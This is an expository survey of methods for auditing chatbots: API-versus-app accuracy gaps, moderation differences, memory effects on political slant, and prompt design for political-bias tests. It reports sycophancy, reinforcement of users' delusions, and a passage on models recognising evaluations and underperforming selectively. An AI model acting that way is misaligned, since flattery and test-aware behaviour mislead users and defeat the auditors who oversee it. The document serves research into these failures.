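Software operated the chat websites as a user would. For each question, it opened a session for every system and route, waited until all were ready, and submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to fall between the two measurements. Each repeat used a new browser profile without cookies, and each question started a new chat. The researchers turned off memory, chat history and, for ChatGPT and Claude, web search and other tools. They could not turn off Gemini's search, so they told the model in the prompt not to use it. They asked each question five times per route, rotating among accounts with the same type of subscription, and graded both sets of answers using the same procedure.

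They estimated the average gap across benchmarks with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression for data that come in groups. The model treats the chance of a correct answer as the sum of an overall level, an amount that the API adds, and adjustments for the benchmark, the system and the question. A hard question lowers scores on both routes, so its adjustment separates that effect from the gap between routes. The model also lets the gap vary between benchmarks.

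The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. When the researchers resampled questions and kept the nine benchmarks fixed, they got 3.2 points and a much narrower interval, from 2.8 to 3.6. The narrow interval describes these nine benchmarks, and the wide one describes benchmarks of this kind in general. All seven systems did worse in the app, and all seven were less consistent there:

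| System | Accuracy gap (API minus app) | Agreement between repeats, API | Agreement between repeats, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 points | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 points | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 points | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 points | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 points | 95.0% | 91.2% |
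| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 points | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question on the same route are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app. For answers that are either right or wrong, the rate of disagreement is twice the within-prompt variance W, so W was about 0.016 through the API and 0.026 in the app. An auditor working in the app therefore needs about two thirds more repeats to reduce the error from within-prompt variance to the same size.

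Sycophancy accounts for much of the average accuracy gap between the API and the app. The gap was 11.9 points on AITA, which tests sycophancy, and averaged about 2.4 points on the other eight benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the poster in both versions of the conflict in 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the app, so a test run only through the API would have found about half the app's rate.

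Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference between the API and the app. The API did better in 40 of those and the app in two, both involving GPT 5.3 Instant. One of the two was the stereotyping test, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

### Trying to imitate the app

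If settings that developers control caused the gap, an auditor could copy the app's settings and keep using the API. Wang and colleagues tested this by placing publicly circulated texts, said to be the companies' hidden system prompts, before the API prompts. This made the API about as inconsistent as the app, with agreement falling from 97.2% to 95.4%, but it reduced the accuracy gap by only 0.1 points. Changing the temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had an effect in one of eight comparisons, but it was too small to explain the general pattern.

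This attempt was less thorough than the main comparison. The circulating copies of the hidden prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and better copies might close more of the gap on AITA, for example. The researchers varied the sampling and reasoning settings on only two benchmarks, and the largest gaps were on others.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the apps and the APIs serve the same checkpoint (saved version of the weights), which is the main limit on this comparison. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the closest model name in the providers' documentation. If ChatGPT's website ran a slightly different checkpoint from the one the API sells under that name, some or all of the gap would come from the difference between the two models. An auditor might be able to check this by running a test like Fang and colleagues' questions at the edge of a model's knowledge in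 the app with search turned off. Prompts and settings have little effect on the results of such a test.

The cause of the gap between the API and the app doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what users receive, because they can look at the app's answers. It matters only for attribution, since hidden instructions, routing or different weights could each produce the gap.

### Long conversations and sensitive requests

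Benchmark questions end after one answer, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with ChatGPT accounts over conversations of 20 turns. The study followed news reports of chatbots encouraging users' delusions. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user without a script, as a person who believed in a conspiracy, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or had a pseudo-scientific theory. The researchers ran 14 openings on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes, which produced 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every answer for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

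GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed somewhat more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT than through the API, but the gap was smaller. OpenAI's documentation described both API models as versions for evaluating what ChatGPT users experience, so they were close to the best match for ChatGPT that an outsider could get.

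The gaps may be so large partly because the conversations are long. The simulated user responds to every answer, so a small difference in the second turn can grow by the twentieth. The GPT-4o result is large enough to hold despite the study's weaknesses. The GPT-5 reversal is less certain, because each opening ran only once per condition and the two graders agreed only moderately (their overall scores correlated at 0.52).

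The API's behaviour also changed over time. On the same 14 openings, the GPT-5 endpoint showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, and about ten times as much helpful as harmful in October. Auditors therefore need to test the API and the app at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did, and again after each update. They cannot measure the gap between the two once and use it to correct later API results.

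Companies might also filter the app more strictly because more people see it. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, a paper in the proceedings of the internet-freedom venue FOCI, report that they do. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both routes. Two of the researchers, working together, and two AI models then judged which answer in each pair was more "moderated", for instance by refusing or adding warnings. Out of 100 pairs for each system, they counted:

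| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

The website has the higher count in every row, and Lipphardt and colleagues take this agreement as strong support. But chance alone would often produce splits of 6 to 4 or 3 to 1, and would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 about one time in eight. Only Claude Haiku's verdicts showed a clear difference, and they matched the human verdicts on ChatGPT only 14% of the time. A separate classifier, which rated each answer alone, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated and 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it labelled 78% of website answers and 89% of API answers as moderated.

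The design has other gaps. The sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements" was a system prompt in the API but part of the user's message on the website. The researchers sent each statement only once per route and included no harmless statements for comparison. The firmest result is the difference in answer length, which can be measured without a judge. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. This shows that the routes differ, but not that one of them censors more.

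### Repeats as a yardstick

An auditor who collects one answer from ChatGPT and one from the API cannot tell how much of the difference between them would also appear between two answers from the same route. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each of 50 patients' questions three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API. They then compared the overlap between answers from different routes with the overlap between repeated answers from the same route.

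When GPT-5.4 answered the same question through two different routes, the two answers shared on average 10.9% of the web pages that either of them cited. Two answers from the same route shared only 17% to 18%. The route therefore had a real effect, but most of the difference in sources would have occurred without it.

Medical content differed less between ChatGPT and the API than style and manner did. The clinical concepts in GPT-5.3's answers overlapped by 61.5% across the two routes and 65.3% within one route. The levels of care that answers named, such as self-care or an emergency department, overlapped about as much across routes as within them. The differences in style and manner changed direction between versions. GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 76% of ChatGPT answers and 54% of API answers, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% of ChatGPT answers and 77% of API answers. On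 this evidence, API results are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT asks follow-up questions, but a fairly good guide to the levels of care it recommends.

### Getting into real accounts

All these comparisons used new accounts, temporary chats or accounts with memory turned off, but ordinary users have histories. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers back. (Wang here is Angelina Wang; Jennifer Wang led the benchmark comparison, on which Ho and Koyejo also worked.) Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations.

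Answers in users' accounts were more varied on all nine. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers through the API and 35% in users' accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. An audit of brand recommendations that used only the API would have greatly overestimated how often users saw either company named.

The test could not show that personalization caused the difference, because the users' answers came from an app with its own instructions and settings as well as from accounts with histories. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo added a short profile of an invented user to API requests, the answers to most questions varied at least as much as the real users' answers did. Adding old conversations had less effect. Personal information can therefore produce that much variety, but something else may have produced it in the real accounts. Recruitment may also have made some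 accounts more personalized than before. The questionnaire, which appears in the preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), guided ChatGPT users through the memory settings and invited them to fill in custom instructions if they wanted to use them in daily life.

Researchers who want more control can create accounts and give them a history. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks from memory in five commercial AI agents, uses the agents' websites because the APIs lack long-term memory. The researchers log in and pass the bot checks by hand, then let software take over. Two invented accounts can differ in a single fact, which allows exact comparisons, but their histories are only as realistic as the researchers make them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes replacing fixed scripts with AI agents that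 play users of different ages or political views. This would make the histories more varied, though an agent playing a 60-year-old Republican may still rely on stereotypes.

Auditors can avoid inventing user histories by using a browser extension. Users install the extension, which sends the auditor's questions through their own accounts and records the replies. Nobody has to copy and paste, so auditors can ask more questions through each account and repeat them.

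### Princeton's audit before the 2026 midterms

For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers used an extension of this kind to separate the effect of memory from that of the rest of the app. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party and other political views, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. The extension then sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

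Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They received the four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels.

Suppose one participant's question gets ratings of −2 and −1 with memory on, and +1 and 0 with memory off. There are four ways to pair an answer with memory and one without, and the ratings in those pairs differ by 3, 2, 2 and 1, or 2 on average. Not all of that is due to memory, because the two answers with memory on also differ from each other by 1, as do the two with memory off. The estimated effect of memory is what remains:

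memory effect = (average gap between settings) − (average gap between repeats in one setting) = 2 − 1 = 1.

The terms cancel on average if memory has no effect, as in Gao and colleagues' MMD. If the similarity of two answers is the negative of the distance between their ratings, the MMD is exactly twice this estimate.

The researchers describe the baseline in two slightly different ways. In their summary, it is the gap between two answers with memory off, while in their diagram's caption, it is the gap between answers in the same setting. The two baselines are the same in the example above, but would differ if memory made the answers more variable.

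The effect averaged across the audit was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It was largest for questions about the news.

That figure measures only how far memory moved the answers. To find the direction, the researchers compared the signed ratings. In the example, the average falls from +0.5 with memory off to −1.5 with memory on, 2 points towards the Democrats. This counts as +2 if the participant is a Democrat and −2 if the participant is a Republican. Random differences between repeats go both ways and cancel out, so the calculation needs no baseline. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

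That is a shift of about 0.08 points on the rating scale. It could come from a slight tilt in most answers, or from a three-point shift in one answer out of 36 and no change in the rest. One of the two published examples shows a three-point shift. With memory off, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

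The judges found such recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four if memory made no difference. Answers with memory on were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage that Tameez (2026) quotes in a Nieman Lab item with the same title as the report.

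An API test of the same election produced very different results. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch reporting, says the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and the model chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers. OpenAI replied that a test through the developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, given the evidence of gaps between API and ChatGPT results. But Convovo's prompt also told the model to name one candidate and not to hedge, and Princeton's questions did not. The contrast between 97% and 2 in 576 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of using the API instead of ChatGPT.

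### How far the Princeton result reaches

Each participant serves as their own comparison, so differences between people can't be mistaken for an effect of memory. Those differences do affect whether the result holds for other users. The participants were willing to let an extension ask political questions through their accounts, and people with very private histories may have declined. If heavy users were more likely to volunteer, the average effect among all users could be smaller than the average among participants, because ChatGPT has stored less about lighter users. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it. Someone who removed a sentence mentioning their job or church would have removed the kind of content through which memory affects answers.

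Political scientists chose the questions, so the averages describe that set and not the mix of questions voters type. The extension also sent the same wording to everyone in a state, which isolates the effect of memory. But real users choose their own words, and a Republican and a Democrat may ask about tariffs in ways that reveal their views. Outside the audit, their answers could therefore differ by more than memory alone would cause.

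AI judges introduce less bias here than in a measurement of ChatGPT's overall slant. If a judge rates every answer half a point too Republican, the error appears in all four ratings and cancels out in the comparison. Judges that recognise personalization are a greater worry, since an answer that mentions the user's town reveals its setting even without a label. AI judges have a mixed record elsewhere. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, GPT-5 agreed with each human grader more than the humans agreed with each other, but Lipphardt and colleagues got very different verdicts from different judges. People could easily check the published examples, but an average shift of a tenth of a point depends on many small judgements.

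Turning memory off also does not turn off personalization. The researchers note that the model often still has access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. The audit therefore measures the effect of memory but may miss part of the total effect of who is asking. It also did not test the API, so it cannot show how much responses with memory on or off differ from those a developer would receive.

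The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost nine days later from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), has the same figures and warning. The finding that memory favours the user's own party (p < 0.05) has less statistical support than the finding that memory changes slant, so it could more easily weaken in the full report.

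### One default or many

In a personalized product such as ChatGPT, both the mix of prompts and the answers to them vary between accounts, so each account has its own default output distribution. A single figure for the product has to average over accounts, and the auditor must choose the weights. Suppose 90 light users each ask one question a week and see a brand in 30% of answers, while 10 heavy users each ask 40 and see it in 60%. Weighting users equally gives a rate of 33%, but weighting answers equally gives 54%, because the heavy users receive most of the answers. A study of how many people a skew reaches should weight users equally, while a study of a company's share of all recommendations should weight answers equally.

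An average slant can hide differences between groups of users. If ChatGPT's memory shifts the answers Democrats get to the left and the answers Republicans get equally far to the right, and the two groups are the same size, the average does not change. Auditors would then measure the same average slant in fresh accounts and real ones, even though the two groups had received different information. They therefore need to report the gap between groups separately.

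Rare failures also don't show up in averages over users. For example, Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung.

With one answer per account, as in the Tesla result, an auditor also cannot tell whether every user has about a one-in-three chance of seeing Tesla or a third of users always see it and the rest never do. In the first case, the app's answers vary more than the API's. In the second, the app gives different groups of users different answers. Repeating the question within each account separates the two cases, just as repeating a prompt does for a model, so Princeton's four answers per question are more useful than single answers from four times as many participants.

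Auditors can still use the API or a new account to describe how a system behaves before it knows anything about the user. For questions about a company's own choices, that behaviour may be the right default to report. To support a claim about what users receive, auditors need to sample real accounts and report the average, how it was weighted, and how much the accounts vary.

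## Political questionnaires and the choice of prompts

Researchers who give political questionnaires to chatbots usually find that the answers lean left. Many use the Political Compass Test, a website quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website combines the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. In January 2023 Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT on the left and libertarian side, and most later studies using other models and questionnaires had similar results.

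Ordinary users seldom send chatbots survey questions, though. The political lean is part of a model's default output distribution only if it persists across other wordings, questioners and tasks.

### When the model does not have to choose

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over these tests. The researchers found 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers. When they left that instruction out, neither version of GPT-4 they tested gave any valid answers. Even the most compliant of the ten models, one of Mistral's, failed to choose about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 invalid answers they read, 63 argued for both sides and only six were refusals. Earlier studies had therefore scored choices that many models often don't make by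 default.

The wording of the question also affected the scores. GPT-3.5's economic score was −1.5 when it was asked how it "perceives" the propositions and −3.2 when it was told to "state" its opinion, and its social score moved from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 map. Still, GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model stayed on the left and libertarian side in all ten wordings, so the objection casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the direction of the lean.

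Röttger and colleagues then asked these two models to write about each proposition, for instance in a blog post, and take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated agreement. Most changes on economic questions were towards the right, and most on social questions were towards the libertarian side. The researchers concluded that auditors should make "local rather than global" claims, limited to the setting they tested.

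### Testing many wordings at once

An auditor can respond to this objection by discarding unstable answers. Ceron, Falk and colleagues did this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), using 239 policy statements that political parties had also responded to on voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They paraphrased, negated and reversed the statements, changed the instructions and the order of the options, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They counted a statement only if the model's stance stayed the same across all the variations. Larger models were consistent on more statements, and on those statements they agreed more with left-wing parties overall. But they also favoured tougher law-and-order policies, which are usually right-wing, and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy, differences that a single left–right score hides.

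An auditor can also keep all the answers and average them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. The researchers drew 300 test configurations for each combination of model, numerical precision and assigned political role. Each configuration set the language (one of 14), the instructions, the symbols for the answers, the order of the options and several other features. Testing every combination would have taken 134,400 configurations per model and role, so they used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small number of draws evenly over the values of each feature; each language, for example, appeared about 21 times in every 300. They read the probabilities of the four answers directly from the models, so their scores contain no noise from sampling answers.

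They also worked out the website's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the results. In this formula, 18 propositions count towards the economic scale, 43 towards the social scale and one towards neither. They used it to calculate what a model would score if it ignored the content of the propositions. A model that always chose the first option in the usual order would score 4.36 points from the centre of the social scale. Reversing the order of the options and of the answer symbols, then averaging the results, brings that score to zero.

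Averaging in this way rules out a preference for a position or symbol as the source of a lean. It also means that a score near zero can come from either balanced or random answers. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre because its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction half the time, as random answers would. In the largest Gemma model, the share pointing that way was 71% for economic answers and 70% for social answers. In the largest Qwen model, it was 67% and 69%.

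The lean therefore persisted across a wide range of wordings, but its size varied. Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In chat-style tests, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved social scores 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian side. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, likewise found that prompt wording changed scores significantly, while standard generation settings had little effect.

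Debevc and colleagues' average gives equal weight to the wordings within each feature, but nobody has matched those weights to the way people write. The quiz's zero point is also arbitrary. The quiz dates from 2001, and there is no reason to think a score of zero corresponds to the average voter in any country today.

### Who the model takes the questioner to be

Most of these tests gave the model no information about who was asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the questions fixed and changed only the questioner's stated identity. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through an API gateway, with no system prompt. They used the Political Compass, 25 questions from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from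 Pew's surveys of Americans. The main experiment produced 30,990 responses.

Pew's surveys show how Democrats and Republicans answered, so Törnberg and Schimmel could check whether the model answered more like one party or the other. They measured distance as the average number of steps along the ordered options needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four options, which 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of Democrats choose, compared with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of Republicans. A model that picks the second option is on average 0.75 steps from the Democrats and 1.2 from the Republicans, so the question counts as closer to Democrats. Moving the model's answer by one step can change that classification. If it picks the third option, the distances are 1.35 and 0.8, and the question counts as closer to Republicans.

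When the prompt included no statement of identity, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. They were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the full set of survey questions. They leaned left on the Political Compass even though agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of its propositions and the left-wing answer to only 20. A general tendency to agree, like the one Röttger and colleagues' results suggest, would therefore push scores to the right.

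For the identity experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel used the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, plus the other two instruments. The survey results were:

| Sentence before the question | Share of questions closer to Democrats, across models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "I'm an AI audit researcher from a university…" | Within 5 points of the share with no sentence |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view…" | 85–93% |
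| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view…" | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive sentence raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. The models' distance from the questioner's own party changed about eight times as much for the Republican as for the Democrat.

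To find out why, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no stated identity, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. They named the Democrats' answer 87% of the time after the progressive sentence and 19% after the conservative one. The researchers take this to mean that the usual audit prompt already suggests a left-leaning questioner, and that the measured lean is partly sycophancy towards that person.

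A ceiling effect could also produce the asymmetry. With a starting share of 70% to 77%, a progressive cue can add at most 23 to 30 points, and it added around half of that. A conservative cue can remove up to 70 to 77 points, and it removed between about two fifths and four fifths of that. As fractions of the maximum possible change, the two effects are much more similar than a ratio of eight to one suggests. Distances have a limit too, because a model that already picks the option closest to Democrats cannot get closer by changing its answer.

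Törnberg and Schimmel accept that their data are consistent with a ceiling effect. They note that models that leaned further left at the start moved further right (a correlation of 0.80), and argue that a fixed ideology would have made those models shift less. But with only six models, the p-value for that correlation is about 0.06. The correlation could also arise without any difference in sycophancy, because if the conservative cue brings every model to roughly the same position, those that started further left have to move further. If there is a ceiling, a small response to a progressive cue is weaker evidence that the model already assumed a progressive questioner, since a left-leaning model with no assumption about the questioner would respond the same way.

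A model may also treat the conservative sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as an instruction to give an answer suited to a conservative, or even to answer as one. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this almost certainly contributes. Another of their prompts is better evidence that this is not the whole explanation. "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" names a conservative think tank but contains no request, and it also moved answers to the right, though by less.

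Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found the same kind of accommodation with a different design. They placed short biographies of invented users before questions from national election surveys. In all the models with enough usable answers, liberal and conservative biographies moved answers in opposite directions. The gap ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. In the Princeton audit, by comparison, ChatGPT's stored memory moved answers by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts and failed more often with conservative users, so the researchers left it out. Averaging its remaining answers would have mixed differences in stance with differences in which users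 got an answer.

The evidence that models adapt to a stated identity is therefore strong, but it is much less clear that their usual left lean comes from adapting to an imagined researcher. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but the imagined questioners' average ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. Also, when asked what the questioner wants to hear, a model with no other information may give its own answer.

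Törnberg and Schimmel also tested more directly whether the lean is mostly deference to an academic questioner. They introduced the questioner as "an ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree or a student. If deference explained most of the lean, the ordinary American and the retiree should have removed much of it. Those two prompts moved answers away from Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032 on the normalised distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, and the student prompt made almost no difference. All three prompts kept the survey format, so they do not rule out an effect of the format itself.

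The baseline also matters in practice, whatever produces it, because it is the answer users get when they reveal nothing about their politics. If that answer leans left because the model has guessed wrongly about the user, the user still reads a left-leaning answer.

Some users unintentionally reveal their political views through their wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared questions about "undocumented migrants" with the same questions about "illegal immigrants", and made similar substitutions on other topics. Averaged over ten models, these changes moved the expressed stance by 0.74 points on the five-point scale. In the three closed models, they reversed the side the model took in an average of 4.2% of pairs. In the multiple-choice tests, the rate was 20.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9% for the other two.

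### Prompts closer to what people type

Readers' judgements, as well as questionnaires, provide evidence of a left lean. Harrison (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in chatbots' discussions of contentious topics. This method also depends on the choice of prompts, because readers can judge only the answers they are shown.

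*IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) gets closer to ordinary use by drawing on five collections of real conversations with chatbots. It combines 3,916 templates for writing requests, of the form "Write an essay about X", with 212 political issues, each phrased in three ways. Both the templates and the issues were extracted from those conversations, and together they give 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts. A stance counts as a bias only if a model expresses it consistently. With so many templates, no single wording can determine the result. But the full set includes every issue equally often, regardless of how often users raise it, and covers only requests for help with writing.

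In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (August 2026), Chalkidis added requests for information and for opinions, and tested whether templates suit them. The study covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts. Chalkidis wrote one set of prompts with templates and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another, using real prompts as examples. Three people and three language models then ranked the prompts in 120 groups of three (one real, one templated and one AI-written) by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with ties allowed.

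| Type of prompt | Share of first places, human judges | Share of first places, model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 39.2% | 39.5% |
| AI-written | 36.1% | 45.0% |
| Templated | 24.7% | 15.5% |

People rated the AI-written prompts about as realistic as the real ones, and the templated prompts as less realistic. But their agreement with one another was low, at 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.65 for the models.

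Chalkidis sent the two constructed sets to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3, and three other models rated the stance of each answer from −2 to +2. On climate change, negative scores mean support for urgent action. GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.63 on neutral requests for information made with templates and −0.39 on AI-written ones, although both sets were supposed to measure the same thing. To fit every template sentence, Chalkidis used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. The phrase for the war in Ukraine, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", caused a similar problem.

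Across the 18 combinations of topic and task with neutral requests, GPT 5.4 mini's answers averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with AI-written prompts. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the divergence. On neutral requests for information about immigration, the two methods gave almost the same result (0.00 and −0.02). Some poor templates can therefore create much of a measured lean.

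The comparison does not show that the AI-written prompts measure a model's stance correctly. Chalkidis had too few real prompts to estimate GPT 5.4 mini's stance from them, so the other two estimates could not be checked against real use. One model wrote all the AI-written prompts, and the questions it wrote as neutral may be milder than the ones people ask. Nobody compared the ratings of the answers with human ratings. An average near zero can mean either that the answers were balanced or that slanted answers cancelled out.

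### Public chat logs and prompts that look like tests

Instead of constructing prompts, researchers could sample real conversations from public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. These are not a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT or Claude, because they date from an earlier time and over-represent users of the websites that collected them. People may also leave out private matters when they know others may read their conversations.

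The public logs have large gaps. Chalkidis found 1,313 usable prompts in them on the six topics. Only four were about the recent US and Israeli conflict with Iran, which began after most of the conversations took place, and only six were neutral writing requests about immigration.

If auditors knew the true mix of traffic, they could correct part of the problem with weights. Let q(x) be the share of prompt type x in the log and π(x) its share among all users. Each answer to a prompt of that type then gets the weight

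w(x) = π(x) / q(x).

If requests for information make up 30% of the log and 60% of real traffic, each one counts double. The correction works only if the log's requests of each type resemble those that other users send, and it cannot make up for types missing from the log. Outsiders also do not know π(x).

If a prompt looks artificial, a model may also recognise it as a test and answer differently than it would for a user. Chalkidis cites Needham and colleagues, who show that leading models can tell evaluations from ordinary use with some reliability, and van der Weij and colleagues, who show that models can be made to underperform selectively. A company might, for example, have trained a model to be careful with political quizzes without changing how it writes campaign speeches. A test based on such quizzes would then show less slant than users see.

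There is good evidence that models recognise political audits, but little evidence about how this affects their answers. In Chalkidis's study, models acting as judges picked out templated prompts much more sharply than people did, but they did not have to answer the prompts. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, announcing an AI audit changed the results by no more than five points. The change may have been small because the models had already recognised the questionnaire, since 91% of their descriptions of the questioner cited the multiple-choice format. A better test would compare a model's answers to the same questions in two forms, one that it identifies as a test and one that it does not.

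### The same answers with a different mix of tasks

Even if a model answered every prompt exactly as it would for a user, its overall lean would depend on how often each kind of prompt occurred. If π(t) is the share of task t and L(t) the average lean of the answers to it, the overall lean is

L = Σ π(t) · L(t).

Consider climate change on Chalkidis's scale, where −2 is strong support for urgent action and +2 strong support for a more moderate policy. GPT 5.4 mini averaged −0.39 on neutral, AI-written requests for information. When users asked for writing that favoured the moderate side, it averaged +1.00. Suppose it also averaged −1.20 on survey items, a figure invented for this example. Three mixes of the same answers give these results:

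| Survey items | Information requests | Writing tasks | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | −0.97 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | −0.05 |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | +0.26 |

In the second row, for example, the calculation is 0.10 × (−1.20) + 0.60 × (−0.39) + 0.30 × 1.00 = −0.054. The model behaves identically in all three rows, but an auditor could report a clear lean towards urgent action, almost no lean, or a slight lean the other way.

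The overall lean also depends on the political views of the people who ask for writing. When they asked for text in favour of urgent action, GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.98. If the writing requests were split evenly between the two sides, the average for writing would be −0.49 and the overall lean in the second row would change from −0.05 to −0.50. The model followed requests for the urgent side more fully than requests for the moderate side, and an auditor who tested only one side could miss this difference.

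An auditor also has to decide whether to count such writing. Chalkidis regards most one-sided essays written at a user's request as compliance with an instruction. An auditor measuring the model's unprompted slant could leave these requests out, or compare how well the model serves each side. A study of how much political text a chatbot adds to public debate should include the essays in its total.

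### What companies measure with their own data

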